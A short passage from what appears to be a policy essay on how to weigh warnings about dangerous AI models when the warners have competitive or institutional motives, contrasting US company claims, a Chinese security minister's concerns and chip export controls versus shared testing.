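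The motive matters more when nobody else can check the claim. If a company says its unreleased model is too dangerous for China to use, and only the company has tested it, readers are right to give the statement less weight because the company competes with Chinese firms. But that is no reason to conclude the model is safe, since a company that benefits from giving a warning would also give it if the danger were real.

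The same caution applies to Chinese warnings. The minister of state security has institutional reasons to describe foreign technology as a threat, but he may still be right that models that find software flaws endanger Chinese infrastructure. American officials worried about the same ability in the same models.

Knowing what someone stands to gain is more useful for judging the remedy they propose than for judging whether the danger is real. There are usually several solutions, and someone who is right about the danger may still propose the one that suits them. One can accept that AI might help a terrorist make a biological weapon and still ask why the answer should be fewer chips for China instead of common tests for everyone. Xiao, who criticises Washington's approach but shares the worry about biology and cyberattacks, argues roughly this.
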